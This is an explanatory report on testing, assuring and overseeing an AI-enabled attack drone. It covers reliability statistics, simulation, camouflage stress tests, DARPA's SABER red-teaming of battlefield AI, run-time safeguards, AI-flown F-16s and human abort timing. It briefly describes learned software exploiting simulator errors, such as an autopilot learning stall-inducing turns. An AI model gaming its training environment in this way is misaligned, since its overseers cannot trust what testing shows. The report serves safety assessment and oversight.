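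The framework sets no pass marks, prescribes no methods of testing or risk assessment, and does not assign responsibilities. Kapusta and colleagues acknowledge that programmes will need more detail before they can apply it. Some of this flexibility is sensible, since software that sorts spare parts needs a different case from the drone's. But it also means two programmes could follow the framework and demand very different amounts of evidence.

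### Can a persuasive case rest on weak evidence?

The definition in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Benign Software* (2014) requires a safety case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". The main objection to assurance cases is that an argument can be compelling without being valid. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people trying to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't.

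A well-organised safety case can hide how much small doubts about its claims add up. Suppose the main claim about a drone depends on five smaller claims, and a reviewer is 95 per cent confident in each. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all five are true is only about 77 per cent, which leaves nearly a one in four chance that at least one is false.

Defenders of assurance cases reply that their structure makes it easier for an outside assessor to find the weak claim. An assessor who reads "the training data cover dusk conditions" can ask for the images, count them and notice that they show every tank from the side. A single overall score would give the assessor much less to challenge.

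This reply is right in principle, but having an assessor is not enough. In 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An outside company, QinetiQ, had been the independent adviser on the aircraft's safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway, after some 30 years of flying, had undermined work on the safety case. He criticised QinetiQ, the manufacturer and the ministry's project team.

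For the drone, the reply holds only if the assessor can see the data behind each claim, has time to study it and can refuse to accept the case. MIL-STD-882E helps a little with the first condition, because it gives the government access to the hazard tracking system and rights to the data recorded there. The programme could also fix the pass marks before testing starts, and pay a second team to argue that the drone is unsafe.

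The 2025 framework would allow all of this but does not require it. The developer sets the rules for review, and its plan names the "appropriate stakeholders" who act as reviewers. Kapusta and colleagues define a system as "assured" once the relevant stakeholders have enough confidence in the main claim and have accepted the case for it. If those stakeholders all work for the programme office, the drone could count as assured before anyone outside the programme has looked at any of the training pictures.

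## How many tests a reliability claim needs

Setting a pass mark before testing only helps if the army also works out how many trials it takes to show that the drone meets it. If the army wants at least nine in ten attacks to succeed, ten successes in ten trials are weak evidence that the drone is reliable enough, because a drone with an 80% success rate would still have about a one in nine chance of succeeding in all ten.

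### The zero-failure formula

Let R be the reliability that the army wants to show, meaning the probability that a single trial succeeds. If the trials are independent, a drone with exactly that reliability will succeed n times in a row with probability Rⁿ. A worse drone has a smaller chance. Testers choose n so that this chance is no more than 1 − C, where C is the confidence they want:

Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C

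Taking logarithms and solving for n gives the smallest sufficient number of trials, rounded up:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

For 90 per cent reliability (R = 0.9) at 95 per cent confidence, the required number of trials, n, is ln(0.05) / ln(0.9), or 28.4, so the drone must succeed in 29 trials out of 29. If the plan allows one failure, testers need enough trials that the probability of no failures or exactly one, Rⁿ + n(1 − R)Rⁿ⁻¹, is at most 5 per cent.

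| Reliability to show, at 95% confidence | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

A requirement that the recogniser mislabel no more than one civilian vehicle in 1,000 would therefore take 2,995 civilian vehicles without a single error.

Testers have to choose the number of permitted failures in advance. If they plan 29 flights with no failures permitted, but extend the test to 46 if they see one failure, a drone with 90 per cent reliability has about a 7 per cent chance of passing instead of 5 per cent.

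A small test can also fail good drones. A drone that is 95 per cent reliable comfortably exceeds the requirement, but it has only a 23 per cent chance of completing 29 flights without a failure. Its chance of passing rises to 32 per cent if the test allows one failure in 46 flights. A manufacturer could reasonably ask for a longer test that allows several failures.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that "95 per cent confidence" means a system worse than the limit would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing the same tests without a failure. It does not mean that the tested system has a 95 per cent chance of meeting the limit.

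For failures per hour, the same reasoning gives the required number of failure-free hours as about three divided by the claimed rate. To show that the drone fails less than once per million hours, testers need about three million failure-free hours. That is six million half-hour flights, or about 340 years for one drone flying around the clock.

### What breaks the formula

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, that the software does not change, and that the trials resemble a random draw from real use. Zhao and colleagues, who study self-driving cars, accept similar assumptions as an approximation for a finished vehicle in unchanging conditions, but these assumptions are harder to accept for a weapon.

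An adaptive enemy makes the trials depend on each other. If one tank survives because its crew has hung netting over the turret, other crews will copy them, and the drone's first failure will lead to later ones. Trials can also be dependent without an enemy. Ten passes over each of 30 tanks make 300 passes, but if the result depends entirely on the tank, the army has only 30 independent trials, which is enough to show 90 per cent reliability but far too few to show 99 per cent.

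Retraining changes the software. If the army flies each of 12 monthly versions 25 times, it will have 300 flights in total but only 25 of each version. Even with no failures, 25 flights support a reliability claim of only about 89 per cent.

Hand-picked test scenarios can miss a weakness. Suppose the drone fails once in 1,000 attacks by day but once in five at dusk, and that a tenth of real attacks happen at dusk. Its true failure rate is then about 2.1 per cent. If every trial takes place by day, the drone has about a 74 per cent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure, which would lead the army to conclude wrongly that it fails less than 1 per cent of the time.

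### The limits of testing alone

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) analyses a typical requirement for life-critical systems, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. A system with that failure probability would run for an average of about ten billion hours before failing. Testers would have to run a single copy for more than a million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years, to expect to see one failure.

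Tracking how reliability improves as programmers fix bugs does not solve the problem. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to data from one program and found that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Redundancy does not reduce the amount of testing needed. An army might fit a drone with two separately developed recognisers and let it dive only if both detect a tank. If each wrongly detects a tank once in 1,000 times, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong once in a million. But Butler and Finelli point out that showing independence takes as much testing as showing the reliability of the whole system. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program failed together much more often than independence would predict. Two recognisers trained on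 the same desert footage would probably share errors too.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They argued that an observer who has no prior opinion of a system and sees it run for some time without failure should give it only an even chance of running that long again without failure. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 10,000 would be about 9 per cent. They also analysed test data from a command and control system, where nearly 12 times as much testing increased the average time to failure less than fourfold. Programmers tend to find the frequent faults early, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the software less.

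*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, with the caveat that very high reliability is hard to show that way.

An attack drone may not need to meet aviation's reliability figures. Littlewood and Strigini observe that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because armed forces accept less protection from the system's own faults in exchange for more protection from the enemy. But the army would still need many test flights to support a claim about a large fleet. To show that wrongful attacks happen less than once in 500,000 flights, it would need about 1.5 million flights without one.

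### Prior evidence and narrower claims

The limit on what anyone can claim about software depends on the system, the available evidence and the confidence required. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) corrected some readers who had taken their 1993 argument to set a fixed limit. They also noted that faster computers had made very large simulated tests practical. The main doubt is then whether the simulation and the method of judging each result are correct.

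Bayesian methods let an assessor combine trial results with earlier evidence. They usually require a complete set of prior probabilities, which an assessor can rarely justify. In the conservative version that Zhao and colleagues developed, the assessor states a more limited prior belief and then calculates the lowest final confidence consistent with it.

Suppose an assessor is 80 per cent confident, before any trials, that the drone fails no more than once in 1,000 attacks. The army wants 95 per cent confidence that it fails less than once in 100. In the worst case, a good drone fails once in 1,000 attacks and a bad one just over once in 100. The odds that the drone is good start at 4 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1. Each success multiplies them by 0.999/0.99, so the army needs 173 failure-free trials, compared with 299 under the simple formula. It would need 83 if the assessor started out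 90 per cent confident, and 326 at 50 per cent.

The reduction in testing therefore comes from the prior confidence, which needs its own evidence. A manufacturer's good record helps only a little. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a development method that has succeeded five times out of five has a six in seven chance of succeeding next time, assuming the next product is similar to the others. Checks on a simple, separate safety mechanism may be better evidence, because engineers can verify the mechanism by conventional methods.

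Possible dependence between trials adds a further complication. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) found that an assessor who starts with too little confidence in a system's reliability can eventually become less confident as successes accumulate. One plausible reason is that a long run of successes is also evidence that the trials are all testing the same thing.

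The army can also make a weaker claim. A record of 1,000 hours without a failure is little evidence about the next 10,000, but on Littlewood and Strigini's formula it gives a 95 per cent chance of no failure in the next 50. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a form of staged deployment based on this idea, in which operators limit the early risk and predict further ahead as safe operation continues. For the drone, the army might first allow attacks only by day in open desert, where it has the most evidence.

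### Covering combinations of conditions

Trials drawn at random from real use include few examples of rare conditions. If one flight in 100 takes place in fog, 299 random trials will include only about three foggy ones. Testers therefore also use designed experiments, in which they vary several conditions at once in a planned pattern so that they can separate the effect of each.

Suppose ten conditions might affect the drone, including light, weather, range, viewing angle and camouflage. If each has three levels, such as day, dusk and night for light, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. At 20 flights a day, flying each combination once would take about eight years.

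Covering every pair of levels takes far fewer flights. Ten conditions form 45 pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of levels, which makes 405 combinations to cover. Each flight covers 45 of them. A standard design covers all 405 in 27 flights, with three flights for each combination. Testers number the levels 0, 1 and 2, fly all 27 combinations of levels for three conditions, and calculate the levels of the other seven from those three. The camouflage level, for instance, might be the sum of the levels for light and weather, minus three if the sum is above two.

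This shortcut leaves 18 of the 27 combinations of light, weather and camouflage untested. If the drone fails only at dusk, in rain, against a tank under netting, the 27 flights could easily miss the fault.

Testing a combination of conditions also does not show that the drone is reliable in it. If the drone fails one time in ten when it is raining at dusk, it has a 73 per cent chance of succeeding in all three flights with that pair. Repeating the whole design ten times would take 270 flights and give 30 for each pair, just enough to claim 90 per cent reliability for a pair with no failures. But the design includes as many flights in fog as in clear weather, so testers would have to weight the results by how common each condition is before estimating reliability in real use.

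The Department of Defense manual on AI-enabled systems names combinatorial testing as one suitable method. It also suggests judging test data by whether they contain the same interactions between features as the operational environment, but it sets no sample sizes. Freeman and colleagues have studied such coverage measures for neural networks. These measures cover only the conditions that someone thought to list, and a recogniser may be reacting to an unlisted one, such as the length of a shadow.

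### Carrying evidence over after an update

After a software update, the army must decide how much of this testing to repeat. A new recogniser does not change the drone's wings, so the army can keep its evidence about those. Deciding how much to retest the recogniser is harder. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a repair can introduce a new fault of any severity, and that the only way to gain confidence in a repair seems to be a long run without failures caused by it.

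The army could give its old results partial weight instead of discarding them all or keeping them all. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer conditions. It assumes 80 per cent prior confidence that the car fails no more than once in 10,000 scenarios in each season, and 90 per cent confidence that summer is no worse than winter. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, testers can be 84.4 per cent confident that the car fails no more than once in 1,000 summer scenarios. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this to about 89.9 per cent. In this example, the 1,000 winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, and the benefit of adding more winter scenarios levels off.

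The car's software stays the same in that example, and the researchers leave software updates to future work. Zhao and colleagues had already extended the method to a thoroughly retrained component, using partial knowledge of how its failure rate relates to the old component's. For the drone, the method's weak point is its assumption that the new version is probably no worse than the old one. Weather records can support such a claim about summer, but no comparable evidence exists for a retrained network.

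The army could get more direct evidence by running both versions of the recogniser on the same new footage. Suppose the old version has already shown 99 per cent reliability at 95 per cent confidence. If, in 299 randomly drawn cases, the new version gets nothing wrong that the old version got right, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the update introduces errors in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. Adding the two 1 per cent error limits, and the two 5 per cent chances that a limit is wrong, gives at least 90 per cent confidence that the new version fails in at most 2 per cent of cases.

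This works for one update but not for a long series. After 12 monthly updates, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 13 per cent on the failure rate, with only 35 per cent confidence guaranteed in that limit. The army would have to run a full new set of trials well before then, including flights, because footage tests only the recogniser.

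## Simulation, stress tests and run-time safeguards

Flights are expensive, and a failed one can destroy the drone, so testers try to find faults on the ground first. They begin with held-out images, which the developers did not use in training, and then run the drone's software in a simulated battlefield. The last step before flight is hardware-in-the-loop testing, in which the software runs on the drone's own electronics while a computer supplies artificial camera images and sensor readings.

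| Step | What is real | Faults likely to appear first | Check against the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images | The recogniser and the pictures | Missed tanks and false alarms on unfamiliar pictures | Recreate the same scenes in the simulator and compare the labels |
| Simulation | The recogniser and the autopilot software | Labels that flicker between frames, turns that lose sight of the target | Replay the same flights on the real processor and compare the decisions |
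| Hardware in the loop | The drone's processor and control electronics as well | Dropped frames, late commands, overheating | Compare timings and decisions with flight logs |
| Flight | The whole drone, the weather and the radio link | Blur from vibration, glare, gaps in the video | Compare with flights by ordinary soldiers in the operational test |

Suppose the recogniser finds 92 per cent of tanks in the held-out images, but the drone dives only after labelling the same vehicle as a tank in five consecutive frames. If errors were independent from frame to frame, it would get five frames right in a row 66 per cent of the time. But real errors cluster, because neighbouring frames look alike. Simulated flights can show whether the drone attacks late or circles some tanks without attacking them.

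The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems recommends bench tests to check whether a system makes decisions in time. If a drone's camera delivers a frame every 50 milliseconds and the processor needs 80 to handle each one, the processor falls behind. After ten seconds it is working on a picture that is 3.75 seconds old, and a lorry travelling at 15 metres a second has moved 56 metres since that picture was taken. A test on a desktop computer fast enough to keep up would not reveal this fault.

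When a flight reveals a new fault, testers should try to reproduce it in the simulator. If they can't, the simulator leaves out something important and may miss other faults too.

### Validating a simulator

A simulator that suits one test may be useless for another. The guidebook refers testers to a Pentagon instruction on the verification, validation and accreditation of models, where accreditation means an official decision to accept a model for a specific use. A simulator that predicts how the drone handles wind may deserve accreditation for testing the autopilot, even if it renders dusk very unrealistically.

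To validate the simulator for the recogniser, testers first state what it must predict and how closely, such as recall for tanks at one to two kilometres by day, to within five percentage points. They then fly real passes, recreate each one in the simulator and compare the results. The simulator's builders should not see these flights beforehand, just as the drone's developers should not see the secret test set.

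Matching the drone's average success rate is not enough, because a simulator can do that without predicting which tanks the drone will miss. Suppose the drone finds the tank in 80 of 100 real passes and in 80 of the 100 simulated copies. If the two sets of results were unrelated, they would still agree in about 68 cases (64 where the drone found the tank in both and four where it missed in both). Agreement in 68 cases would therefore be no better than chance.

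Testers also need the drone's actual software, and the guidebook warns that they may have to negotiate access to it in the contract. Simulating 10,000 half-hour flights at normal speed would take one computer about seven months. At 100 times normal speed it would take about two days, but some decision software works properly only in real time, so the faster runs may be less realistic.

### How learned software goes wrong in a simulator

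Errors in a simulator can mislead testers about any software, and they can also change how software trained in it behaves. Suppose the maker replaces the drone's autopilot with one that learns by trial and error in a simulator, and the simulator understates how much lift the wings lose in a tight turn. Overly tight turns may then score well in training, so the autopilot may learn to turn so tightly that a real drone would stall. The guidebook calls the mismatch between simulated and real conditions the "reality gap".

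The recogniser can be misled in a similar way. If the simulator's artists drew the tanks in more detail than the lorries, a recogniser trained on those pictures might learn to look for fine detail instead of turrets. It would then score well in that simulator but badly outside it. Testing it in a separately built simulator might expose the problem, and real footage probably would.

Leaving a rule out of training has much the same effect as leaving out some physics. AI-controlled F-16s beat human pilots in all five simulated dogfights, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). But the developers had not yet trained the software to follow safety rules, including those that stop a pilot from breaking the aircraft.

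### Weather, damaged pictures and camouflage

Stress tests change the conditions until the system fails. Some tools do this by altering existing images. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* describes one called DeepTest, which changes an image's brightness, contrast, scale and angle to find cases the network gets wrong.

Testing a recogniser on gradually worsening images is more informative than giving it a single "bad weather" score. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) tests CLIP, a model that relates pictures to text, by covering pictures of military vehicles with grey bars or artificial rain streaks or snow specks. The share of the picture covered rises from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 5 per cent. If the drone's recogniser stayed accurate up to 30 per cent and then became much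 less accurate, the army would have a usable limit for the drone's operating envelope.

Grey bars are a crude substitute for what an enemy would use. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) studied real camouflage at TNO, a Dutch research organisation. They had 360 training photographs of 15 types of military vehicle, none camouflaged. They used image-editing AI to add artificial foliage, netting or multi-spectral camouflage (covers that also hide a vehicle from sensors such as infrared cameras), and trained detectors on the original and edited pictures together.

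They then tested the detectors on 303 real photographs of camouflaged vehicles. They scored them by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well a detector both finds objects and labels them correctly.

| Real camouflage | Test photographs | Vehicle types | Gain from training on edited pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foliage | 93 | 7 | 20.1 points |
| Netting | 141 | 7 | 14.4 points |
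| Multi-spectral | 69 | 4 | 4.4 points |

The multi-spectral gain came only after the team adjusted the editing model using 14 pairs of pictures. Realistic edits also helped more than covering parts of the vehicles with black bars, which suggests that good performance on pictures with black bars is weak evidence of good performance on vehicles under real netting.

The study is useful to testers because it checks artificial training pictures against real photographs. But the photographs are mostly close-ups from ground level, in which the vehicle is usually easy to see. The detectors mainly struggled to tell similar vehicles apart, whereas a detector on a drone two kilometres away may miss a tank entirely.

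An army short of camouflage photographs might want to use edited pictures for testing as well. It would have to validate the editing software as it would any other simulator, and it should use different software from what the maker used for training, since the recogniser may have learned that software's quirks.

### Deliberate deception

An enemy looks for the conditions in which a drone fails, so failure rates from randomly chosen trials are a poor guide to how it will perform against deception. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper, argues that testing ordinary and unusual conditions is therefore not enough. It lists false sensor signals, decoys, electronic interference and biased training data among an enemy's options.

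Tests should cover a drone's sensors together. Suppose a drone has both a colour camera and a thermal camera, and a dummy tank fools only the colour camera. If the drone attacks when either camera detects a tank, it will be wasted on the dummy. If it attacks only when both cameras detect a tank, it will ignore the dummy, but a real tank can then escape by hiding from just one of them. A test with only dummies would favour the stricter rule without showing that it can miss real tanks.

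Most research on deceiving AI has taken place under closely controlled conditions. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, started a programme called SABER to find out what works in the field. *SABER* describes the security risks of AI-enabled battlefield systems in operation as "largely unknown".

DARPA's SABER programme is building a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft in repeated exercises. According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), the programme lasts 24 months and has four stages. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says that the team will receive different amounts of information about the systems, so that DARPA can measure how much inside knowledge helps an attacker. Those measurements would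 help an army decide which details of its vehicles and aircraft to protect most carefully.

DARPA does not appear to have published any SABER results by early December 2026. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million SABER contract that includes field tests, so some of the work may continue into 2028.

### Monitor, switch and fallback

Since testing cannot find every fault in a learned component, engineers can also limit the damage it can do. A run-time safeguard monitors the component in operation and switches control to a simpler system when a limit is near. The main published description of such safeguards for aircraft is *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021), from the civilian standards body ASTM. It mainly concerns uncrewed aircraft, and ASTM lists this edition as active.

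F3269 allows an aircraft to use a "complex function", such as a neural network, that has not gone through the usual aviation checks. Four trusted parts surround the function. An input manager checks the sensor data for impossible or inconsistent values. A safety monitor compares the aircraft's behaviour with a trigger threshold, and a switch passes control to a recovery function when the monitor triggers it. The monitor can return control to the complex function once the danger has passed.

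The trigger threshold lies inside the real safety limit, leaving time for the recovery. Crossing the threshold is part of normal operation, but if the aircraft crosses the limit, the safeguard has failed.

Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who helped revise the standard, explain the thinking behind it in *ASTM F3269*. The trusted parts need the level of assurance that the complex function's job would normally require. Engineers can achieve this because they are much simpler than the complex function. An earlier researcher described this approach as using "simplicity to control complexity".

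A run-time safeguard protects an aircraft only in conditions where a monitor can detect the problem and a recovery function can fix it. A drone's safeguard does not cover flight over snow if the altimeter is unreliable there, or flight in icing conditions if the motor is too weak to climb with ice on the wings. The designer then has to add another monitor or recovery function, or forbid flight in those conditions.

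F3269 is also meant to let makers update the complex function after certification without redoing much of the approval, which would suit a maker who retrains the recogniser every month. But a poor update could trigger the safeguard so often that the drone, though safe, couldn't do its job. ASTM therefore recommends specifying an acceptable false alarm rate and warns against using a safeguard to make up for poor design.

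### A minimum altitude

Suppose the drone must stay at least 100 metres above the ground while it searches. If it is descending at speed v, the monitor must trigger the recovery at a height of at least:

100 + vt + v²/(2a) + e

Here t is the delay before the recovery takes effect, a is the upward acceleration the drone can achieve, and e is the largest altimeter error. This example uses half a second for t, 10 metres per second squared for a, and 5 metres for e.

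| Descent speed | Height lost during the delay | Height lost while levelling out | Trigger height, with altimeter error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 2.5 m | 1.25 m | About 109 m |
| 20 m/s | 10 m | 20 m | 135 m |
| 40 m/s | 20 m | 80 m | 205 m |

A fixed trigger at 205 metres would be safe at all three speeds, but it would interrupt many harmless descents. A trigger that varies with speed avoids this. An outside assessor can check the formula by hand, measure the three constants on a range, and test the monitor with deliberately dangerous commands. Retraining the software that chooses the flight path does not change the constants.

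US Air Force F-16s already carry a system that takes over when a crash into the ground is imminent. ASTM describes the human pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious, as the unassured function in such a system.

A safeguard that takes over suddenly can spoil a manoeuvre that needed only a small correction. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) presents one that gradually mixes the pilot's command with a recovery manoeuvre as the aircraft approaches a limit. It repeatedly predicts whether the aircraft could still recover without breaking a limit. In five flights covering 14 scenarios on the X-62A, a modified F-16, it kept the aircraft within limits on altitude, acceleration and area even when pilots deliberately tried to break them. The safeguard supervised human pilots in these flights, not AI, and its guarantee depends on an accurate model of the aircraft.

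### Is this a lawful target?

An attack drone must descend below 100 metres to hit a target. It therefore has to switch off the altitude safeguard when it dives, which is when a mistake by the recogniser can kill people.

A safeguard against unlawful attacks would have a simple recovery function, at least early in the dive, because the weapon could pull up and not strike. The monitor would be harder to build, because no sensor measures lawfulness as an altimeter measures height. A tank whose crew is surrendering may look the same as one whose crew is about to fire. A civilian lorry carrying ammunition may be a lawful target, while an army lorry serving as an ambulance generally is not. Even an attack on a real tank can be unlawful if it would cause excessive harm to nearby civilians.

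To judge all this, a monitor would need to recognise objects and understand the situation, so it would be at least as hard to verify as the recogniser. In F3269's terms, the drone would have a recovery function but no trusted monitor, and the safeguard would not cover the decision.

Simple run-time monitors can stop a drone from attacking outside a set area, after a set time, or within 500 metres of a listed hospital. These checks reduce the number of wrong attacks, but they cannot distinguish a tank from a bus inside the permitted area. Avoiding wrong attacks there still depends on the target-recognition system, the commander who chose the area, and any operator with time to step in.

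An enemy can also exploit the recovery function. The white paper on civilian research recommends that a drone follow cautious, pre-planned behaviour when it loses contact, and that the operator regain control once the link is restored. This is sensible, but if the drone always flies home when it loses its link, the enemy will have good reason to jam it. Deception tests therefore need to cover the safeguards as well as the recogniser.

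### The X-62A

The best-known flight tests of learned software in a combat aircraft were part of DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme and used the X-62A, which belongs to the US Air Force Test Pilot School in California. In December 2022, software from three companies and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory flew the aircraft against simulated opponents with simulated weapons. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but "some differences" from the simulator's results.

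In September 2023, the X-62A spent two weeks flying practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The flights began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose passes, with the aircraft coming within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour. Two pilots aboard the X-62A monitored the software and could disconnect it. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that they never had to during the dogfights.

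The team made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over that period. It sometimes loaded new AI software in mid-air. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, the aircraft's safety trips, which disconnect the software at set limits, let the team fly an updated version within hours. Because the 21 flights tested many versions of the software, they are weak evidence about the reliability of any one version.

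DARPA and the Air Force declined to say how often the AI won. DARPA's programme manager told Defense News that the purpose was to show that they could test such software safely in air combat. The flights support the claim that this can be done safely in an aircraft with safety trips and two pilots aboard, but they do not show that the software could fight a war. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A work did not include real-world sensors, contested environments, uncooperative opponents or missions other than air combat. The opponent in September was a real aircraft, but its pilot was taking part in a planned test.

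### AI-flown fighters by 2026

The X-62A continued its combat tests in 2024, according to DARPA's *ACE*. By mid-2026, testing had moved from this one-of-a-kind aircraft to ordinary F-16s. DARPA (2026) announced in July that AI was flying an F-16 at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, under the VENOM programme. Engineers had added a kit that connects the AI to the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software. A pilot stays in the cockpit and can return to manual control with a switch.

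The announcement presents the VENOM flights mainly as a step towards a fleet of test aircraft, which should let developers try more software and collect more flight data than the X-62A could alone. It does not mention dogfights, weapons or enemy interference in the flights. DARPA plans to use the fleet to test several AI agents, and later several aircraft together, in combat beyond visual range. At that distance, usually only sensors can detect an opponent, so these tests should depend much more on imperfect sensor data than the 2023 dogfights did. Valpiani, the DARPA programme manager at the time, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs and how far anyone can trust it in war.

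## Testing whether human supervisors can step in

Where no run-time monitor can judge a target, the operator's abort button may be the last protection against a mistaken attack. The US requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment" doesn't define anything measurable, so testers have to break oversight down into things they can record. The Department of Defense acknowledges in its guidebook on autonomous systems that its measures of how people work with autonomous machines are "not yet comprehensive or mature".

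| Measure | How testers could record it for the drone |
|---|---|
| Time available and time needed | Compare how long an abort remains possible with how long operators take |
| Information shown | Ask operators what the drone has selected and which of its functions have failed |
| Detection of wrong recommendations | Insert wrong labels and count how many the operators notice |
| Success of an abort | Count how often the drone pulls up after the operator presses the button |
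| Workload | Add drones or radio traffic until the operator's results get worse |
| Loss of communications | Cut or delay the link at different moments and record what the drone and the operator do |

The Department of Defense's manual on AI-enabled systems calls for cognitive and physiological measurements of operators, which could include tracking where they look. But it defines "response time" as how quickly the system responds to its user, and "workload" as how much work the system can handle. Testers therefore need to measure the operator's response time and workload separately, because a drone that responds to a command within half a second is of little help if the operator takes 20 seconds to decide.

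### A time budget for the drone

Suppose the drone waits ten seconds after selecting a target, then dives for eight seconds and cannot pull up in the last three. An abort then has to take effect within 15 seconds of the selection. All figures about the drone, including the typical times below, are invented.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| The picture and the alert reach the operator | 1.5 s |
| The operator notices the alert | 2.5 s |
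| The operator studies the vehicle and decides | 6 s |
| The operator presses the button | 1 s |
| The command reaches the drone and takes effect | 1 s |
| Total | 12 s |

The typical operator decides with three seconds to spare, so one who takes five seconds longer will be too late. Testers should therefore report the slow cases as well as the average.

Stopping a wrong attack depends on more than speed. Suppose operators recognise 85 per cent of the drone's wrong targets as wrong, decide in time in 90 per cent of those cases, and have a working link in 97 per cent. If these chances are independent, operators stop about 74 per cent of wrong attacks. The figure could well be lower, because the vehicles hardest to recognise probably also take the longest to judge. A perfect radio link would raise it only to about 77 per cent, so the army would gain more by improving the picture or the training.

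An operator supervising two drones spends 9.5 seconds on each alert. If the second drone selects a target less than 6.5 seconds after the first, the operator will get to the second alert too late. If the army removes the ten-second wait so that the drones can catch moving targets, the operator has only five seconds for a task that takes 12. The abort button would still work on a test bench, but a typical operator couldn't use it in time.

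### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, and the deaths of their crews led to several official inquiries. On the night of 22 March, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

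The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, heading directly at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. US Central Command found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

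The battery crew could have held their fire, and the inquiry concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But they had little reason to doubt the symbol. The Tornado's IFF had a fault that the aircraft's crew did not know about. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so its crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were also very broad, because they covered many types from around the world, not just the threat from Iraq.

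On 2 April, two Patriot batteries misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as an incoming missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. Soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, but Central Command's public summary gave no details.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles. It engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, and almost certainly stopped at least eight. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 1,000 for a missile (a hypothetical rate), crews would have faced 41 false alarms and nine real ones. A crew that trusted every alarm would have been wrong about four times in five. The board found that running Patriot largely automatically,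 and training crews to trust its software, suited a heavy missile attack but not airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control, which would require changes to software, displays and training.

The armed forces knew about some of these weaknesses before the war. The Defense Science Board noted that the encrypted IFF mode had performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing's finding that 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had eroded some of the skills control officers needed to keep track of aircraft.

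Other checks missed the problem. Ground staff tested the Tornado's IFF before the engines started and it worked, but investigators had no firm evidence that it answered any challenge during the flight. They also learned that some power failures might not trigger a cockpit warning. The Patriot crew's training had not focused on recognising false alarms. Neither public summary describes an earlier test of the situation that killed the Tornado's crew, in which a friendly aircraft resembles a missile and does not answer the challenge.

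### How doctrine and training change oversight

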